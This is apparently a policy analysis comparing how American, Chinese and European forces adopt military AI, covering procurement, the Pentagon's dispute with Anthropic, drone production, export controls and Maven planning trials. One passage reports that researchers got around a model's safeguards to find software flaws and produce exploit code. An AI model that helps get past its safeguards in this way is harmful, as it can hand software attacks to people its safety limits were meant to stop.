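The gap between the models that the two armies actually run could be larger or smaller. The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so a Chinese unit can install one on its own computers without negotiating with anyone. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* includes a procurement notice for a DeepSeek-based system to command a "cluster" of unmanned vehicles. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber range, a closed network for practising attack and defence.

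The Observatory, part of CSET, uses such notices to argue for tighter limits on the chips that China can buy. Washington's 2022 limits don't seem to have stopped the Chinese military from getting AI chips. Datenna, a company that sells data on Chinese firms, found no significant drop afterwards in the number of AI chips that military-linked buyers acquired (*Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army*, 2024). The count doesn't measure the chips' quality, and some of the notices were for types of processor that Chinese companies also make.

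The export controls could still be working as intended. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of the best chips, but running one for a headquarters takes far fewer. The controls can therefore hold back Chinese laboratories, and widen the gap that Epoch measures, without preventing the Chinese military from using the models those laboratories produce.

### What the American forces use

Hegseth's AI Acceleration Strategy, one of three memoranda dated 9 January 2026, was the Pentagon's third such strategy in four years. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) points out that the six-page document repeats a goal the department set about four years earlier, to make its data centrally available for training AI. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) explains the three memoranda to military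 contractors.

The strategy sets up seven "pace-setting projects", each led by one person. According to MeriTalk, the department intends to judge success by speed, usage and operational impact. One project, Swarm Forge, tests new ways of fighting with AI. Another, Agent Network, is for AI agents that help run a battle and support commanders' decisions. Agents are programs that carry out a series of steps on their own instead of answering one question at a time. A third project, Enterprise Agents, is for office work, and the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO, describes it as building a "playbook" for developing such agents. These descriptions are still promises, because none of them includes the number of units that fight or work with agents.

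In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website that gives its staff access to commercial language models, and counted more than a million users within about two months. That number is impressive for such a large bureaucracy, but it includes anyone who logged in only once.

In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one anonymous official said he had told his team not to bring him anything they had not run through AI at least once. Another said that with a paid account at home he could do in 20 minutes what took him four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil did not let him build agents, connect the models to other software or use them in his email. Access evidently varies, since a GenAI.mil team was teaching sailors in Hawaii to build agents in July. The second official's estimate is only one person's impression, but it implies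 a twelvefold difference in speed. Most of that difference must come from the restrictions, because GenAI.mil also offers leading American models.

The Maven Smart System is the clearest case of use in war. American forces relied on it for targeting in the war with Iran.

### What Chinese procurement notices show

Chinese strategists want AI in every part of intelligentized warfare, and Probasco and her colleagues at CSET found that the military has requested it for use on land, at sea, in space and in cyber operations. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* lists unmanned combat vehicles, ship tracking and deepfake tools among the systems they describe. The organisers of the September 2025 military parade in Beijing prominently displayed drones and autonomous aircraft meant to fly beside piloted jets. The display does not show that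 the software works or that any unit has trained with these aircraft.

Contract awards are better evidence than requests because someone has agreed to deliver. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* covers 2,857 AI-related awards from 2023 and 2024. They went to 1,560 organisations, of which only 338 won more than one. Close to three-quarters of those 338 were companies or institutions outside the traditional defence sector, although state-owned firms and established research institutes dominated the top of the list.

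The large number of small suppliers could mean that the Chinese military is good at drawing on private companies, or that hundreds of units are buying systems that don't work together. An earlier CSET comparison of American and Chinese purchases in 2020 found the same pattern in a smaller sample, with 119 Chinese contracts spread over 102 suppliers. Universities won 14 per cent of the AI contracts in China and 3 per cent in the United States, which suggests that a larger share of the Chinese work was research.

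Reuters reported in October 2025 that researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. They estimated that human planners would need 48 hours. Nobody outside the university has shown that the system's assessments are good.

Chinese officers are less confident. Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles on military AI and found that many experts worried about poor data, inadequate testing and vulnerable networks. In its study of the 2020 contracts, CSET suggested that fear of losing those networks could push the Chinese military towards AI that runs inside the weapon.

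### The dispute over Anthropic's terms

At the start of 2026 the Pentagon's classified systems relied on one frontier model, Anthropic's Claude. The company's contract ruled out using it for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In January Hegseth ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. By mid-February it was pressing four leading AI companies to accept similar wording, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

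Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts what happened next, based on a court's account. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered the whole government to stop using the company's products. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reported that Hegseth also forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude a risk to the department's supply chain, and on 6 March the department's chief information officer gave everyone at most 180 days to remove it.

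OpenAI announced within hours of the ban that it would supply models for the classified networks. According to Scientific American, the company at first accepted the Pentagon's terms, then added limits on surveillance after protests.

Replacing the software took much longer than finding a new supplier. In mid-March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to begin replacing the Anthropic tools then in use in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The 180 days ended on 2 September. Eight days later Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told Vincent and other reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved, and that Maven had switched months before. On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's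 tools, in an article Prensa Libre also published as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). The break may have been less complete in cyber work, since officials have said that the National Security Agency, part of the same department, relies on Anthropic's Mythos.

The change therefore took a little over seven months, about as long as China's average lag in models. It is hard to say what the forces lost in that time. Michael said that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the replacement had no operational impact, according to *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026). Both men have an interest in describing the change favorably, because Michael led the failed negotiations and Palantir sells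 Maven. Nobody has published how many hours the engineers spent on the change or what they would have built instead. The Pentagon did end up with several suppliers, and Michael considers its earlier dependence on one company a mistake because the best model changes so often.

The courts have not settled the dispute. Hegseth had issued two designations against Anthropic, each under a different law. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of them, finding that the administration had unlawfully punished the company for its views on AI safety (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted Hegseth's concern that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during an operation (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of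 Anthropic*). Anthropic maintains that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. On 13 October it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and as of 20 November Morse predicted that the court would probably agree (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

### Drone production

The United States has had trouble buying cheap drones in large numbers. In 2023 the Biden administration started the Replicator programme to deliver several thousand autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Steckler writes that it had delivered only hundreds by August 2025. Most were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each, while most of Ukraine's expendable drones cost less than $1,000.

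The current programme, Drone Dominance, aims to buy about 300,000 small drones by 2027 with a little over $1 billion, or roughly $3,300 per drone. Ukraine uses about 9,000 drones a day, a rate that would use up the entire American order in about 33 days. A Ukrainian company with a British partner won the first phase of the competition, more than ten points ahead of the next entry.

American companies find it hard to compete on price, partly because they can't use Chinese components in weapons. One manufacturer said this makes building a drone "literally 100 times more expensive". That figure seems too high for a typical drone, but even a fivefold difference would matter in a programme that depends on buying drones in large numbers.

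By Steckler's figures, Chinese companies hold more than 80 per cent of the world market for drones and 90 per cent of the American commercial market. Those are mostly civilian sales, so they don't measure the Chinese military's promises or its use of drones. A civilian camera drone would not last long against military jamming, but its motors, batteries and much of its assembly work are similar to those of a military drone, and both Russia and Ukraine built their drone forces with Chinese parts. In a long war, China could probably expand production much faster than the United States, and it could cut off American manufacturers that still depend on its components.

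One American exception is LUCAS, an attack drone that engineers copied from Iran's Shahed. Its manufacturer, SpektreWorks, may have as few as 15 employees. The company won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025 and had the drone in combat less than a year later. Steckler cautions that nobody yet knows how many drones the company can make.

### Combat data

American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran. Drones from companies founded by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt have flown thousands of missions in Ukraine. The Chinese military has not fought a war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, apart from border clashes. In January 2026 China's defence ministry announced an investigation into General Zhang Youxia, one of the few senior officers who had fought the Vietnamese.

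Combat helps to train AI only if somebody keeps the data in a usable form. The manager of Project Linchpin, the US Army's programme for supplying trusted AI, said in 2024 that the army's data was in "pretty tough shape", scattered and unlabelled. The technology chief of a navy AI task force said that warships were capturing only a tiny share of the data they produced.

The usefulness of combat data also depends on the kind of war. Pictures of Iranian missile launchers in the desert probably help little in finding Chinese launchers in forested hills. China can watch American and Taiwanese ships in peacetime, in the same waters where it would have to find them in a war over Taiwan. But it can't observe how those ships would behave under fire, or whether its own officers would trust the software when an enemy was trying to deceive it. The American advantage lies more in the experience of crews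 and commanders than in data ready for training.

### Eight barriers to adoption

Steckler, who flew with US Army aviation before becoming a researcher, divides the obstacles to military AI into eight types. His main example is autonomous drones, which are among the hardest cases because the software has to work inside a small machine that the enemy is trying to jam or shoot down.

Technical problems come first because other problems matter only once a system works. The best object-recognition models that run on small onboard computers perform about 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions. People also adapt to being watched. In one test, US Marines fooled an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees.

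The army's long attempt to pair drones with Apache helicopters illustrates cultural inertia. According to the colonel in command, the pairing raised the mission success rate in Iraq in 2006 from 80 per cent to as much as 95. The army later chose the Shadow, an ageing reconnaissance drone that could not take off in some wind and rain that an Apache could fly in, so crews started leaving it behind. The army still kept the programme going until 2025, and in 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for persisting with the programme.

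Bureaucracy slowed Replicator, which had no budget line of its own and had to use the services' existing contracts. One office managed the Switchblade as an aircraft and another as a munition. Politics can also block changes that an armed force wants. The air force has tried for more than ten years to retire its Global Hawk surveillance drone and spend the money on one better suited to electronic warfare, but committees in Congress have repeatedly refused.

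The AI boom can itself limit military production. Blue Water Autonomy, an American company that builds crewless ships, competes for engines with data centres, which buy the same Caterpillar models for their generators.

Testing takes time even after a fast start. The navy signed the contract for the Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, in 2012, and it first flew about a year later. But the navy did not clear it for operations until 2019 and decided to give it up in 2024. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its testing office by nearly 74 per cent. The cut may bring equipment to units sooner, but the units will have less reason to trust it.

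Trust also affects integration, which means fitting a system into the way a unit fights. While the US Navy was fighting the Houthis in 2024, one warship's captain postponed an AI software update because he was unsure about using it in combat. The last barrier is human oversight. Pilots told Steckler that they had waited about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. Software that finds a target ten minutes sooner makes a large difference when permission takes five minutes, but a relatively small one when it takes an hour. Some of that delay protects civilians, so removing it would put them at greater risk.

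Steckler's examples show that each barrier exists but not how much delay it causes, and several of the examples predate the current generation of AI. He expects a total war to lower most barriers, because leaders would accept more risk and Congress would pay. Building factories and training crews would still take time. Ukraine was already fighting for its survival when the United States agreed in May 2023 to send it F-16 fighters, but the first did not arrive until August 2024.

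China probably has similar problems, but outsiders see much less of them. Journalists, congressional hearings and former officers who write about their careers expose American failures. Chinese officers have no such outlet for reporting failures such as drones left in a warehouse. Comparisons based on public information may therefore make American adoption look worse relative to China's than it is.

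### Whether seven months matter

If adoption takes years, differences in adoption speed can erase a seven-month lead in models before it reaches the troops. Suppose that American forces need 24 months to turn a new model into trained units and Chinese forces need 18. A Chinese model released seven months after its American counterpart would then reach its users only one month later ($7 + 18 - 24 = 1$). If Chinese forces instead needed 30 months, it would reach them 13 months later.

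This argument is strongest for weapons and new ways of fighting, and weaker for systems already in use. Most of the delay comes from connecting data, training staff and changing procedures, and an army doesn't have to repeat all of that for every new model. After the ban on Anthropic, the Pentagon replaced the model inside Maven within months, in the middle of a war. In an army with such a system, planners and analysts could get most of the benefit of a seven-month lead. On that view, Hegseth's rule that forces should get new models within 30 days makes sense, provided that users can put them to use.

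The official who needed four hours for 20 minutes' work already had good models. The Pentagon could help him a great deal by changing its own restrictions, even if the models got no better, though some of those restrictions protect secret networks from intruders. For now, the gap between what American companies can offer and what American forces use seems at least as important as the gap with China.

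### How each side cites the other

American officials often cite Chinese progress as their reason for moving faster. When Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator in August 2023, she said it would help overcome China's advantage in mass, meaning more ships, missiles and people. In his January 2026 strategy, Hegseth calls AI adoption a race and tells the military to build on its lead over adversaries.

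China's 2019 defence white paper accuses the United States of seeking "absolute military superiority" through new technology. It warns that China faces "technology surprise and growing technological generation gap" and concludes that the country must put more effort into modernisation. In 2017 Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military, had already found that the military's early thinking about AI drew on close study of American programmes, including the third offset.

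Such passages are better evidence of how governments justify moving fast than of why they do it. A ministry that wants drones for other reasons will still mention the rival when it asks for money. The war in Ukraine would have given both countries reason to buy cheap drones even if neither had feared the other. Replicator is the strongest sign of a real reaction to a rival, because Hicks designed it to counter a specific Chinese advantage by a set deadline.

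Procurement notices add to the alarm because foreign analysts can read them long before a system arrives. A Chinese unit that requests DeepSeek software to command a group of vehicles may never receive a working system. The Emerging Technology Observatory still uses that request as evidence for restricting China's access to chips. Those restrictions give Beijing another reason to want military AI that doesn't depend on American technology.

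## Budgets, contracts and fielded systems in Europe

Europe has no single military to compare with the American or Chinese one. The EU helps pay for the defence industry and regulates its market but has no army. NATO commands multinational operations and runs shared headquarters systems, but almost all the troops and drones belong to national governments. The United Kingdom belongs to NATO but has left the EU. *Making defence European again* (Loss, Prochwicz Jazowska and Puglierin, 2026) recommends working with this arrangement, using NATO for command, the EU for money and smaller groups of states when speed matters.

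### Money

ELIAMEP, a Greek think tank, puts European defence spending at €864 billion in 2025, up 14 per cent in a year. That figure is far too high to be the combined spending of the countries that would be defending themselves against Russia. The European Defence Agency expected the EU's 27 members to spend about €381 billion that year, and Britain spends a little over £60 billion. ELIAMEP's figure probably comes from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which reports in dollars and counts Russia and Ukraine as part of Europe.

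There is no reliable figure for how much of this goes to AI. France has a separate AI budget of about €300 million a year for AMIAD, the defence ministry agency it set up in 2024. The EU's own grants are small. *The European Defence Industry Programme* (Murgia and Marrone, 2026) describes a scheme that offers €1.5 billion over 2026 and 2027, including €300 million to support Ukraine. That is about 0.2 per cent of what EU members spend on defence. A separate EU scheme, SAFE, lends governments up to €150 billion, but they can spend it on artillery shells as well as software.

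Britain is investing £1.6 billion in domestic AI, including civilian AI, according to a minister quoted in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Of this, £500 million is for companies and £1.1 billion is for hardware. The Defence Investment Plan, Britain's plan for equipping its forces, was late. In June 2026 UK Parliament's *Urgent question* (2026) asked the defence secretary how the delay affected the country's ability to defend itself.

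Private investors also put nearly $9 billion into European military technology in 2025, according to the German Marshall Fund (2026). *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a Chatham House paper (Bego, 2026), cites an estimate of $7.7 billion for American and European start-ups combined between January and October. The two figures must cover different kinds of companies or investment, and neither measures how much equipment the forces received.

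### Models

Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, reports that Europe has one company close to the frontier, France's Mistral, and that its models trail the American ones. Google DeepMind is based in London but owned by an American company. Nolan also cites Epoch AI's estimate that the United States and China together control about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure.

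In June 2026 the European Commission proposed a law to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. The proposal is part of a package that aims for €422 billion of investment over a decade, though the Commission has not confirmed who will pay. Even if funded, the new data centres won't help European forces that need better models next year.

### NATO's purchase of Maven

NATO's main AI system, the Maven Smart System, is American. NATO's technology agency, NCIA, completed its purchase on 25 March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations (NCIA, *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system*, 2025). Rozouvan, in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*, reports that NATO bought it without competition in six months, one of the fastest purchases in its history. Nine member states were already using Maven. Breaking Defense's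 *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) notes that NATO chose it while its members were quarrelling with Washington about tariffs, Ukraine and the future of the alliance.

Maven connects NATO's separate command systems so that staff can work with data from all of them in one place. It can also enforce the conditions countries attach to the data they share. In SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, AI chief of NATO's Maven team, gives the example of a commercial image marked "not for targeting". The software can keep that image out of the targeting process, so staff don't have to remember the restriction.

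NATO's Maven Smart System reached full operational capability on 22 June 2026, according to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). NATO's headquarters announced this on 30 June, Rozouvan reports in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*. Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026) instead dates the announcement to August, when the Joint Warfare Centre reposted the news. Full operational capability means that Maven met the command's requirements, not that it helps headquarters make better decisions. NATO's security board also cleared the system for classified networks.

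Maven has more than 10,000 users at NATO, a small share of the armed forces of 32 countries, because the system is meant for headquarters. Getting staff officers to change how they work is the harder problem. Colonel Arnel David, the American who directs the team, told Forces News in *Melting the frozen middle* that generals and admirals support the system, but many officers of his own rank would rather keep using PowerPoint.

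David says NATO has full sovereignty over its Maven because it owns the data, stores them on its own servers and controls updates. A Palantir employee told SIGNAL Media that the alliance owns the software too. These arrangements should stop anyone in Washington from switching the system off. But NATO would need Palantir's engineers for major repairs and new versions, and the US government could forbid the company to supply them. Without this support, a headquarters might work normally for months before its software became outdated.

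The language models inside Maven are easier to replace. The platform can run any model, and NATO names those of Mistral and the American company Meta as examples. Some European governments also want to replace Palantir. According to the newsletter essay *Shifting the Narrative*, France's domestic intelligence service is switching to ChapsVision, a French company with about €300 million in revenue, and its German counterpart has signalled that it will choose ChapsVision too. Neither service runs military operations, so their choices are weak evidence that ChapsVision could replace Maven.

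### The export controls of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for a small group of trusted partners working on cyber defence. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to get a licence before giving access to any foreign person anywhere in the world, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone, including Americans.

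Fable 5 became available again on 1 July, after 19 days. Al Carns, a member of parliament quoted by Nolan, said that British hospitals, companies and researchers had lost access to it. The European Commission objected that the controls should not discriminate, according to the headline of Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it.

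There is no public evidence that any European armed force lost a system it was using. This is to be expected three days after a release, because militaries normally need much longer to approve a model for their networks. Secrecy could hide some effects, especially in cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government let a set of American organisations resume using Mythos 5 on 26 June, and four days later the company was still negotiating access for its international partners.

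The order was issued because researchers at Amazon had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws, which had nothing to do with Europe. Anthropic later found that every model it tested, including a Chinese one, could reproduce the most worrying result, code that exploited one of the flaws. The risk also extends beyond one company. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

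Close relations with the US government or American companies offer only limited protection. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested both models before their release, but British users lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else. The earlier American ban on Anthropic had also raised questions in London because the British armed forces use Palantir's software. The Ministry of Defence's *Palantir* (2026), a written answer to parliament, said that the ministry was satisfied with the assurances it had received but did not describe them.

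A permanent cut-off would do more harm than those 19 days, but Europe would still have AI. It could use Mistral's models, any American models whose weights it had already downloaded, and Chinese models with published weights. If Epoch AI's average lag of seven months applied to the Chinese models, Europe would fall about that far behind the American frontier. Few defence ministries would want a Chinese model on a classified network, though, so in practice the loss would depend on how far Mistral is behind. Losing American satellites, intelligence or support for Maven would probably be worse, because Europe has fewer substitutes for them.

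### What governments have ordered

The table lists some of the larger recent orders. In these orders, France and Germany chose domestic suppliers, while Britain bought American software. Poland, which borders the Russian territory of Kaliningrad, spent about 4.5 per cent of its GDP on defence in 2025, the highest share in NATO.

| Buyer or user | Supplier and product | Size | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
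| Ukraine | Helsing (Germany), HF-1 and HX-2 attack drones | 4,000 and 6,000 drones | announced by February 2025 |
| Germany | Helsing and Stark (Germany), attack drones | about €270 million each at first | February 2026 |
| France | Mistral (France), language models | no published price | December 2025 |
| United Kingdom | Palantir (United States), data software | about £240 million over three years | December 2025 |
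| Poland | WB Group (Poland), Warmate attack drones | almost 10,000 drones | May 2025 |

The French and Polish deals are framework agreements, which set the terms for later orders. Mistral's agreement lets the French forces run its models on infrastructure that France controls, which would protect them from an American export order, but it doesn't show how many units use the models or for what. *Shifting the Narrative* says investors value Helsing at €17 billion, but that figure reflects expected sales and doesn't show how widely its products are used either. When Helsing announced the order for 6,000 HX-2s, it said its first factory could make more than 1,000 a month, but actual deliveries could be much lower.

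The British government said in October 2025 that it had sent Ukraine more than 85,000 drones in six months. Ukraine uses about 9,000 drones a day, so that supply would last a little over nine days. All 6,000 HX-2s would last less than a day. This comparison understates the value of the HX-2, which can fly up to 100 kilometres and should be able to hit targets that most small drones can't reach. Still, Europe would need far higher production to fight a war like Ukraine's.

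European forces also need to stop drones. In November 2026, NATO opened a marketplace to help members buy counter-drone equipment faster (NATO, 2026). It could save months of paperwork, but that won't help much if the factories that make interceptors are already at full capacity.

### Data and designs from Ukraine

European forces have little recent combat data that would help them fight Russia, while Ukraine has more than anyone else. By the end of 2024, one Ukrainian system, OCHI, had collected about two million hours of drone video. In March 2026, Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that allies could train AI models on the country's battlefield data. NATO and Ukraine also run a joint centre in Bydgoszcz, Poland, to turn lessons from the war into training.

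These data suit European needs unusually well, because Russian forces attacking Poland or Estonia would use many of the same vehicles that models have learned to recognise in Ukraine. But the data will become outdated as Russian troops change their camouflage and jamming, so European forces need a steady supply of new recordings and people to label them. Ukraine decides who gets access, and its interests may not always match those of European companies that compete with Ukrainian ones.

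European companies also get designs that Ukrainian troops have already used in combat. Germany's Quantum Systems has a joint venture with the Ukrainian company Frontline Robotics to build up to 10,000 drones a year in Bavaria, and Britain plans to make thousands of Ukrainian-designed interceptor drones a month. *Shifting the Narrative* adds that Fire Point, a Ukrainian company, makes drones and cruise missiles that aren't subject to American arms export rules. A government worried about depending on Washington could therefore gain more from a Ukrainian licence than from developing its own weapon. But making the drones in Europe doesn't give European armies the Ukrainian crews' experience, and they still have to train enough crews of their own.

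### Behind whom?

The Estonian research institute ICDS (2026) argues that Europe must be able to use military AI without the United States, and that this requires advanced models. It says armed forces need these models to coordinate strikes with other actions, such as cyberattacks or jamming, on land, at sea, in the air and in space. ICDS describes adoption among NATO's European members as uneven and sees a growing difference in policy between Washington, which puts speed first, and Europeans, who pay more attention to safety and accountability.

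Bego is more hopeful about Europe's chances. She divides the AI race into a race to build the best models, a race to spread AI through the economy and a race to find uses for it. She thinks smaller countries will be better able to compete if the emphasis shifts away from building the best models. Her paper covers the AI industry but not how useful AI is in battle, so it doesn't show that European armies are good at using it. She also sets aside the possibility of artificial general intelligence, so her argument would do little to reassure anyone who expects the kind of intelligence explosion that Aschenbrenner describes.

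Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor of technology and regulation, doubts that Europe has to catch up. She told Nolan that if the gap is only a few percentage points, closing it may not justify an all-out race. She would rather see Europe build smaller, more efficient models, and she points out that talk of falling behind helps the companies that sell AI. Wachter was speaking about AI in general, and a few percentage points could matter more to someone defending a network than to an office worker. But her doubt is still relevant to defence ministries, which seldom say how much military benefit they expect from a slightly better model.

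Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, took the opposite view after the June shutdown, saying that the most capable models in drones, drone defences and cybersecurity now decide "who wins and who loses in warfare". That is doubtful for drones, which can run on very small models, but more plausible for cybersecurity, where the newest models can find flaws that older ones miss.

In headquarters, connecting systems may matter more than the model, because even a better model can't plan with data that one ally's system can't send to another's. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, expects NATO's advantage to come from using AI throughout its digital networks, and thinks victory will require control of the radio spectrum. Lubecke compares the problem to the world wars. He says armies had tanks and aircraft in the first, but radio let them work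 together in the second.

Whether Europe is behind also depends on which rival it is compared with. Europe clearly trails the United States and China in AI models and computing power. But European governments are not preparing to fight the United States, so lagging behind it matters mainly because it gives Washington leverage over them. China matters more as a source of drone parts and as Russia's supplier than as a likely opponent on European soil.

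European armies expect to fight Russia, which has no frontier AI company. Europe is probably ahead of Russia in AI models, although Russia can also run Chinese ones. But Europe has less combat experience. Lubecke notes that some of the world's most combat-experienced soldiers now serve in hostile countries and have learned to fight with autonomous weapons. Russia has also built a wartime drone industry, while many of Europe's orders are still small.

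Against Russia, drones, ammunition and trained crews seem more urgent than a European frontier model. A brigade in Lithuania that runs out of interceptors in its second week of fighting would gain little from planning software that is seven months newer. The main exception is cyber defence, where Europe has good reason to want secure access to the best models, either by building them or by getting firmer guarantees from the companies that do.

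## Experiments and exercises with military AI

Planning software is easier to test than most military AI, because an armed force can give the same problem to people with and without the software and compare the results. The US Air Force has run a series of such trials in Las Vegas. A country that is a few months behind still has AI, so its disadvantage should be smaller than that of the people who worked without AI in these trials.

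### The planning trials at Nellis

The best-known trial took place in September 2025 at a Las Vegas office of a squadron from Nellis Air Force Base. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, by Henley, is the Air Force's own account of it. Six companies and one in-house team built software that proposes courses of action, meaning outlines of which forces should do what and in what order. A course of action for a bomber gives its route and the tankers, jammers and reconnaissance it needs. American, Canadian and British operators worked on the same kinds of problem, such as moving aircraft after an attack on their base.

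The software produced plans in under a minute, while people typically took about 19 minutes. The best tool's plans were rated viable and tactically valid 97 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for the human plans. The Air Force did the rating itself, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). Neither account gives the number of operators or plans, or mentions whether the raters knew which plans came from software.

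Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the trial, told Breaking Defense he had deliberately taken the operators beyond their normal training. Most of them knew air operations, but they had one hour to solve problems that also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They had to remember about 20 pages of documents and spreadsheets, and they worked with unclassified substitutes for their usual data. The operators therefore scored 48 per cent while doing unfamiliar work under stress, and an experienced joint staff would probably do better.

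The best tool also had a lot of help from its developers, who had cleaned up all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use. In a war, somebody would have to repeat that work whenever the data changed. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) adds that the trial was only a two-week sprint. Comparing the best of several tools with people in general, rather than with the best human team, also favours the software.

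Proposing courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's method for producing a plan that units can carry out. If every step took equally long, completing this one instantly would save about 8 per cent of the total time. Ohlund said none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use.

In an earlier trial, in July 2025, people and AI software each matched weapons to targets. People produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the AI produced ten in about eight seconds, a general says in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The AI produced about 400 times as many plans per minute, but some of them would not have worked because of subtle errors, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather.

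In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Ohlund gave a lower figure for the same trial, saying that the software was 16 times faster and made errors about as often as people did. Two of the tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems, or about 300 per problem. Nobody can read 300 proposals during a battle, so the benefit depends on whether the software ranks them well.

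Ohlund also said that a single correction to one company's algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from about 70 per cent to more than 90. If one correction can add 20 percentage points, a force whose model lags slightly behind its rival's could still do better by preparing its data and checking its software more carefully.

In May 2026 the Air Force linked three AI functions, ranging from identifying objects to proposing courses of action. Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said his team could now finish five or six tasks in the time it had needed for one a week earlier, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. Some of that gain may have come from a week's practice. A fivefold gain is large but far below 400-fold, probably because Sochia counted the whole task, including the work that people still do.

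### Twenty people instead of 2,000

The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which began with simple simulations and progressed to live fire at practice targets. In these exercises, soldiers find possible targets, check that they are lawful, assign them to units and fire at them. The most quoted figure about Maven comes from the corps. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that a cell of roughly 20 people using the system matched the performance of the American targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The 2003 cell had more than 2,000 staff and was reputed to be the most efficient in US military history.

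The comparison is meant to hold performance constant, but Probasco doesn't say whether that means targets per hour, accuracy or something else. The 2003 cell worked during an invasion, with real enemies and civilians, while the corps fired at practice targets. The corps also had the benefit of 20 years of non-AI advances in satellites and networks. Probasco points out that army staffs without Maven lack easy access to satellite images, so some of the saving comes from access to data.

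The two numbers may not count the same people either. At least 21 companies worked on Maven, and their engineers aren't counted among the 20. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led Maven's development at the corps, has since described a much smaller reduction. He said the system let a staff plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq War with a tenth of the manpower, according to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, which cites The Economist. Both figures could be right, since he was talking about planning a whole operation, but a tenth is easier to believe of a real headquarters than a hundredth. By 2026 CSET was repeating the original comparison, saying that a 20-person team did what had "required a team of 2,000", without mentioning the practice targets.

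The corps could also match the old cell's speed without matching its accuracy. In some tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts working with the corps. Army leaders hope firing units using Maven will eventually accept or reject 1,000 targets an hour. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per target.

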